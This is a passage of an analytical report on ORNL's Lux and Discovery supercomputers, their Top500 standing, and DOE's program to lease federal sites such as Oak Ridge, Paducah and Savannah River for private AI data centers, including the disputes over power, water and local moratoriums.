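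Lockwood (2024), in *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt*, wrote that private industry was paying for the development of AI hardware and that DOE had little influence over it. His example was Summit, ORNL's flagship before Frontier and the first supercomputer with Nvidia's Tensor Cores, the circuits that now do most of the arithmetic in AI. He found no mention of them in Summit's launch publicity and concluded that the machine had no bearing on their invention. Almost half of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter of 2024 came from four customers. If DOE can't shape the market as a buyer, building a machine that a chip company also wants for its own testing is a sensible way to get current hardware.

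Published criticism of the Lux deal is scarce. The closest is Lockwood's note on the financing, in which he says he understands that AMD will buy time from ORNL "on some sort of cost recovery basis". That would mean AMD pays what its share costs to provide, with no profit for the laboratory. Such terms would be fair if AMD had paid for a large part of the hardware, but generous to AMD if DOE had paid for most of it. Outsiders can't judge the terms until the partners publish how they split the cost of the hardware.

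The deal is also relevant to House Democrats' worry that the Mission would favor a select few firms. DOE described only Discovery as competitively procured. Through Lux, AMD gains a large test site and a say in which new partners use part of the paid time. A rival chip company might have wanted to bid for these advantages. But a day later, DOE announced a similar partnership with Nvidia and Oracle for machines at Argonne.

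### Lux beside other machines

The ten fastest machines on the Top500 list did not change between June and November 2026, according to TOP500 (2026). The table compares Lux with some of them. Its last column shows scores from a second test, which allows lower precision. These scores come from TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), published in June before Lux was ranked. A dash means the June summary gave no score.

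| Machine | Rank, November 2026 | Main test, FP64 (petaflops) | Mixed-precision test (exaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, Shenzhen | 1 | 2,198 | 7.9 |
| El Capitan, California | 2 | 1,809 | 16.7 |
| Frontier, ORNL | 3 | 1,353 | 11.4 |
| Aurora, Argonne | 4 | 1,012 | 11.6 |
| Eagle, Microsoft | 7 | 561 | – |
| Lux, ORNL | 14 | 221 | – |

On the main test, Frontier is about six times as fast as Lux, and LineShine is ten times as fast as Lux. In June, LineShine became the first Chinese machine to take first place since 2017. DOE's machines held the top three places when Gil testified in December 2025 and now hold second to fourth.

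The main test measures how fast a computer solves a huge set of linear equations at FP64. The result is a reasonable guide to performance on some simulations but a poor one for AI. The mixed-precision test does much of the same calculation with shorter numbers and then corrects the result. LineShine drops to fourth on that test because it uses only CPUs and has no circuits for low-precision arithmetic. Aurora moves just ahead of Frontier. The mixed-precision test doesn't involve an AI model either, and it does not measure how fast a machine can feed training data to its GPUs, how well it keeps a training run going for weeks when parts fail, or how many users' questions it can answer at once.

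Streiffer told Reuters that Lux would deliver about three times the AI capacity of current supercomputers. Reuters did not specify which computers or what precision he meant. The closest public figures are 20 exaflops for Lux and 11.4 for Frontier, a ratio of less than two. But Lux's figure is a theoretical peak at FP8 and Frontier's is a measured score on a different task, so they can't confirm or refute his estimate.

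The list also leaves out many commercial AI clusters, because owners decide whether to submit a score. One exception is Microsoft's Eagle, in the company's Azure cloud, which scored about two and a half times as much as Lux. Eagle was already fourth on the list in November 2024, so it is hardly the best a technology company can build in 2026. Only 27 machines joined the list in November, the fewest ever. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, linked the slowdown to AI data centers taking up the new hardware. Lux's fourteenth place is therefore weak evidence of its rank among the world's AI computers.

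If Argonne completes its planned Solstice supercomputer, it will have far more AI computing power than Lux gives Oak Ridge. DOE's partnership with Nvidia and Oracle is to give Argonne two machines, Solstice with 100,000 Nvidia GPUs and Equinox with 10,000, according to UChicago News' *Department of Energy announces partnership with Argonne, NVIDIA and Oracle*. Lux has about 4% as many GPUs as Solstice would have, though this is a rough comparison because chips from different makers differ in speed. The target for Equinox was the first half of 2026, Marshall (2025) reported in *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer*. GovCIO later wrote that Nvidia was still helping Argonne build both machines.

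### Research on Lux so far

The most solid result from Lux is its benchmark score. Amir linked the machine with research on nuclear fusion and weather prediction, but it has run for only a few weeks, which leaves little time for findings in either field.

AMD's two examples from mid-2026 came from Frontier. One was a study of materials for producing tritium, a fuel for future fusion reactors. The other was plant imaging, where AMD reported that analysis time fell from 168 hours to less than a minute. This seems to be the greenhouse work at ORNL, but AMD's figure for the old method is 14 times the 12 hours that Rosendo and colleagues reported. AMD may have counted a different job or included waiting time. It offered the imaging example only as a sign of what Lux could do.

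### Discovery

HPE will build Discovery on the GX5000, its next generation of supercomputer hardware. The machine will use AMD's "Venice" CPUs and MI430X GPUs, along with a new storage system. AMD expects ORNL to receive it in 2028 and open it to users in 2029.

The choice of GPU matters most for simulation. Su told Reuters that the MI430 was a special variant of AMD's next AI chips that kept important features of traditional supercomputing. AMD promises "full native FP64 precision", meaning the chip has circuits for 64-bit arithmetic instead of emulating it with several less precise operations. Discovery could then take over Frontier's simulations as well as train AI models, whereas Lux has too little FP64 capacity to replace Frontier.

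AMD and HPE also plan to move data faster within each node and across the machine, an approach AMD calls "Bandwidth Everywhere". Fast processors often sit idle while they wait for data. On a third Top500 test, which imitates the way many scientific programs move data through memory, Frontier reached only 14 petaflops, about 1% of its main score. AMD also promises that programs written for Frontier will run on Discovery without difficulty, and that the new machine will do more work for a similar amount of power.

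None of these promises includes a specific speed. DOE expects performance "far exceeding Frontier", and Streiffer told Reuters that he expected enormous gains but couldn't predict their size. DOE and ORNL also talk about connecting Discovery to quantum computers, but they don't give a design for the connection. On the current schedule, the first users will probably start work after Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a different president may decide how much of Discovery's time goes to the Genesis Mission.

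## Private AI data centers on federal land

ORNL runs Lux for the Genesis Mission and paying partners. Under DOE's federal-land program, by contrast, a company leases land from the department, pays for construction and power, and runs the data center for its own customers. DOE gets no computing time unless it negotiates a separate deal. The program began in April 2025, seven months before Trump signed the Genesis order, and is based on his other orders about AI, energy, faster permits and nuclear reactors.

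DOE started with a list of 16 candidate sites and asked companies and the public for comments. The sites already had energy infrastructure, and new power plants there, including nuclear ones, might get fast permits, according to *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country*, a notice from DOE's nuclear energy initiative GAIN. On July 24, 2025, DOE chose four of them: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation, the Paducah uranium enrichment plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Wright called the plan a step toward "the next Manhattan Project". DOE then invited bids for each site separately. It issued the request for Idaho on September 9 and those for Oak Ridge and Savannah River on September 30, according to DOE's *NNSA Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025). The request for Paducah followed in November.

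### What DOE offered at Oak Ridge

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) covers two sites within Oak Ridge's city limits. DOE reserved the first, about 95 acres immediately west of ORNL and outside the laboratory's fence, for data centers. The second is up to 150 acres at the East Tennessee Technology Park, where the K-25 plant enriched uranium for the Manhattan Project. DOE would accept a data center, a power plant or both at the second site.

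About 83 acres of the K-25 land belong to the Manhattan Project National Historical Park, and a preservation agreement allows only commemoration and interpretation there. The parties to the agreement would have to amend it before a company could build on that land. DOE presumed that any new building there would need to convey the scale of the original K-25 building, which was a mile long and covered more than 44 acres. A developer that avoided the park land would have had up to 67 acres at K-25, or about 162 acres across both sites. Cleanup rules prohibit the use of groundwater at both sites, so a tenant would need water from the city or another supplier.

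The tenant would take the land as it is and pay for site preparation, construction, utility connections, permits, insurance and any property taxes. DOE proposed a lease of 20 to 30 years with options to renew, according to *Request for Proposals*, a summary of the bid documents by the contracting service Sweetspot. When the lease ended, the tenant would have to remove its buildings and restore the land, unless DOE decided to keep the buildings without paying for them. The draft lease for the laboratory site did not set the rent. It allowed DOE to end the lease in a national emergency or if ORNL's mission changed. This protects the laboratory but could worry banks financing a building worth billions of dollars.

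The U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025) said that applicants alone would fund the projects. Federal loans were still possible, since DOE's loan office can lend up to 80% of an energy project's eligible costs, though a company that leased federal land below the market rate might face restrictions.

DOE ranked the return to the government and the bidder's financial strength highest among its criteria for choosing a developer, and together these outweighed the rest. The bidder's organization and past performance came next, and the project description and the plan for carrying it out counted least. This order suits a landlord, who wants a good return and a solvent tenant. But bidders had to explain their schedule and power supply in the plan, and such projects are most likely to fail because of power. *Department of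 Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, identifies grid connections and access to transmission lines as the largest potential weakness of big new power plants.

DOE explicitly linked only the site beside the laboratory to ORNL's computing needs. It wanted to find ways to use the site to support the laboratory's work in supercomputing, AI and quantum computing from as early as October 2028. It also hoped for a consortium of US technology companies, and required bidders to describe how being close to ORNL would help them innovate. None of this committed DOE to buying computing, and each project had to be viable without the department's money. DOE expected six to 18 months of preparation and one to two years of construction. A developer chosen in early 2026 could have opened a data center between mid-2027 and mid-2029, so October 2028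 was realistic but not assured.

### DOE turns the proposals down

AMD, Intel, Oracle and the power company NextEra Energy were among the attendees at DOE's industry day for the Oak Ridge sites on October 15, 2025. Proposals were due on December 1, but DOE paused the process the following month. BidPulsar's *Request for Proposals* (2026), a copy of the federal contract notice posted on January 26, states that DOE had "temporarily paused" all its current requests for AI and energy projects on its land, pending a review.

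DOE later went ahead at other sites but not at Oak Ridge. In late August 2026, Ben Williams, a spokesman for DOE's cleanup office there, said the department had received proposals by the deadline but was turning them down for now. It would focus on completing and signing leases at Paducah and at Portsmouth, Ohio, according to Pounds's article *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* for the environmental news site Hellbender Press. Williams also said DOE had not decided whether Oak Ridge's future would include large data centers. There is no public sign of a later decision.

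Williams gave no reason beyond wanting to focus resources elsewhere, and he described all three places as well suited to AI and power projects. Size may have counted against Oak Ridge, since Paducah had about 785 acres available. Demand from other industries may also have played a part, because it leaves DOE with less need of a data center to bring the land back into use. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Reuse of Wartime Lands in Volunteer State* (2026) promotes Oak Ridge as a center for nuclear companies. DOE has transferred more than 2,500 acres there for economic reuse, and businesses on that land have announced about $10 billion in planned investment. They include Orano, which plans a uranium enrichment plant, and Kairos Power, which is building reactors.

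If DOE chose a developer for the Oak Ridge site in early 2027, the data center would open between mid-2028 and mid-2030 under DOE's schedule. Only a fast project could meet the October 2028 date. The decision doesn't affect Lux or Discovery, which are separate projects.

### How far the other sites have come

Selection gives a company the right to negotiate, but the company still needs a signed lease, which DOE cannot finalize until it completes an environmental review. The table shows the latest public status of each site.

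| Site | Selection | Lease | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield and NextEra, July 2026 | Not yet signed in late August | DOE expects completion in 2031 |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | Project announced in March 2026 | Not yet signed in late August | No confirmed start |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum, July 2026 | In negotiation since July | Still planned in December |
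| Idaho | None announced | None | None |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None; proposals turned down for now | None | None |

Paducah has the most detailed plan. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) put the private investment at more than $100 billion. Brookfield, an investment firm, is to develop and run the data center campus, and NextEra is to build and own the power supply. DOE expects about 8,000 construction jobs but only 600 permanent ones. Tamborrino's *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (2026) reported that the full campus would draw up to 1.8 gigawatts, including 1.2 gigawatts of computing capacity. The rest presumably covers cooling and other equipment. The article gave 2032 as the date for the full campus, a year later than DOE's date.

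The agreement the companies had signed by July 29 was a partnership, not a lease. Kentucky's utility regulator must also approve the agreement to supply power. DOE expects the cleanup of the old plant to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, so decontamination will still be under way when the data center opens, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026), an Associated Press story.

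In March 2026, DOE announced a data center project at Portsmouth, another former enrichment plant, which was not one of the four sites Wright chose in 2025. DOE later described Paducah as building on the same partnership model. By August the two sites had become DOE's priorities.

At Savannah River, the National Nuclear Security Administration chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease in phases. The planned one-gigawatt data center would have two gigawatts of its own generation, using natural gas at first and advanced nuclear power later, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). The plan includes no date for the change to nuclear power, so the site could depend on gas for many years.

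Idaho had by far the most land, with 44,000 acres prioritized for rapid development, and was the first to invite bids. Applications were due on November 7, 2025, and Perkins Coie expected DOE to announce its selections by December 19, but DOE seems not to have selected anyone. The January pause applied to requests for applications, the type of solicitation DOE had used in Idaho, and there is no public sign that the department has resumed the process there.

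### The arguments over power and water

DOE argues that its sites already have much of what a data center needs. Paducah, for instance, has transmission lines, a water system, fiber-optic cables and room to build. A project there can also bring jobs and tax revenue to a town that lost its uranium plant in 2013. Perkins Coie noted that efforts to reuse closed industrial sites go back to earlier administrations and have support in both parties. But the firm doubted that federal ownership would speed up construction much, because the bid documents did not seem to offer large exemptions from environmental and historic-preservation reviews.

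DOE acknowledged many of the objections before it received any bids. An appendix to the Oak Ridge request lists possible harms, including higher electricity costs for nearby residents, a less stable grid, greater water use, pollution and damage to wildlife habitat, as FedScoop's *Energy seeks proposals for AI data centers at Oak Ridge* noted.

The dispute over electricity costs depends on who builds the new power plants and when. At Oak Ridge, DOE was willing to let a data center open on grid power and add its own generation later. Until then, it would have competed with other customers for the regional supply. At Paducah, DOE says the project will have more generation and storage than it needs and will send the excess power to the grid.

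*Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site* (Patel, 2026), a report for the trade magazine POWER, described the campus's supply as 4.6 gigawatts of dedicated generation, but 2.6 gigawatts of this are batteries, which only store electricity already generated. The gas plants would generate two gigawatts, just 0.2 more than the campus could draw at full size. If a large turbine were out of service while the campus was running at full load, the batteries could fill the gap for a time, but then the campus would have to draw on the grid or cut its use. DOE also cites Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which NextEra and two of the local utilities have joined, but Tamborrino noted that the pledge is nonbinding. The Kentucky regulator's decision is a stronger safeguard for customers. Savannah River's plan includes twice as much generation as its data center would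 need, if Amentum builds all of it.

Closed-loop cooling reduces the water a data center takes in by recirculating the same fluid, but it uses more electricity, and many power plants need river water for steam and cooling. Academic experts estimated that the data centers planned along the Savannah River would consume at least 20 million gallons a day, mostly through power plants (Van Brimmer, 2026, *Savannah River draws water-thirsty AI data centers on GA-SC border*). DOE's one-gigawatt data center is one of 12 projects planned there and would account for roughly a sixth of their combined demand of about 6.3 gigawatts. Van Brimmer cautioned that some of the electricity would come from plants elsewhere on the grid. Tonya Bonitatibus, who leads the conservation group Savannah Riverkeeper, said she wasn't sure where developers thought the water would come from.

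### County bans and federal land

Opposition has also grown around Oak Ridge, which lies in Anderson and Roane counties. Both counties adopted two-year moratoriums on data centers in 2026. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an environmental group in nearby Knoxville, wants an 18-month national moratorium so that governments can first set rules on pollution, cost and transparency.

Pounds said the county moratoriums do not apply in Oak Ridge because the city has its own planning and zoning ordinances. Both DOE sites are inside the city. Even a city ban might not have stopped a data center beside ORNL, since local zoning does not apply to federal property there. DOE promised only to coordinate new development with local governments. At K-25, where the neighboring land is no longer federal, DOE expected tenants to follow the city's industrial zoning.

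This exemption helps explain why federal land appeals to an administration that wants to build quickly. The Society of Environmental Journalists' news summary *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) lists overcoming local opposition among officials' aims. But federal ownership removes only some obstacles. A utility still has to connect the site, and at Paducah a state regulator can still reject the power agreement.

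ORNL is studying ways to reduce data centers' demand for electricity. In February 2026 it announced the Next Generation Data Centers Institute, where materials scientists, computer scientists and cybersecurity experts are to work on problems that include energy efficiency and cooling. Streiffer said the electricity needed for AI data centers could double or triple in the coming decade. More efficient cooling would save power and, indirectly, some of the water that power plants use. Total demand will also depend on how many more data centers companies build.
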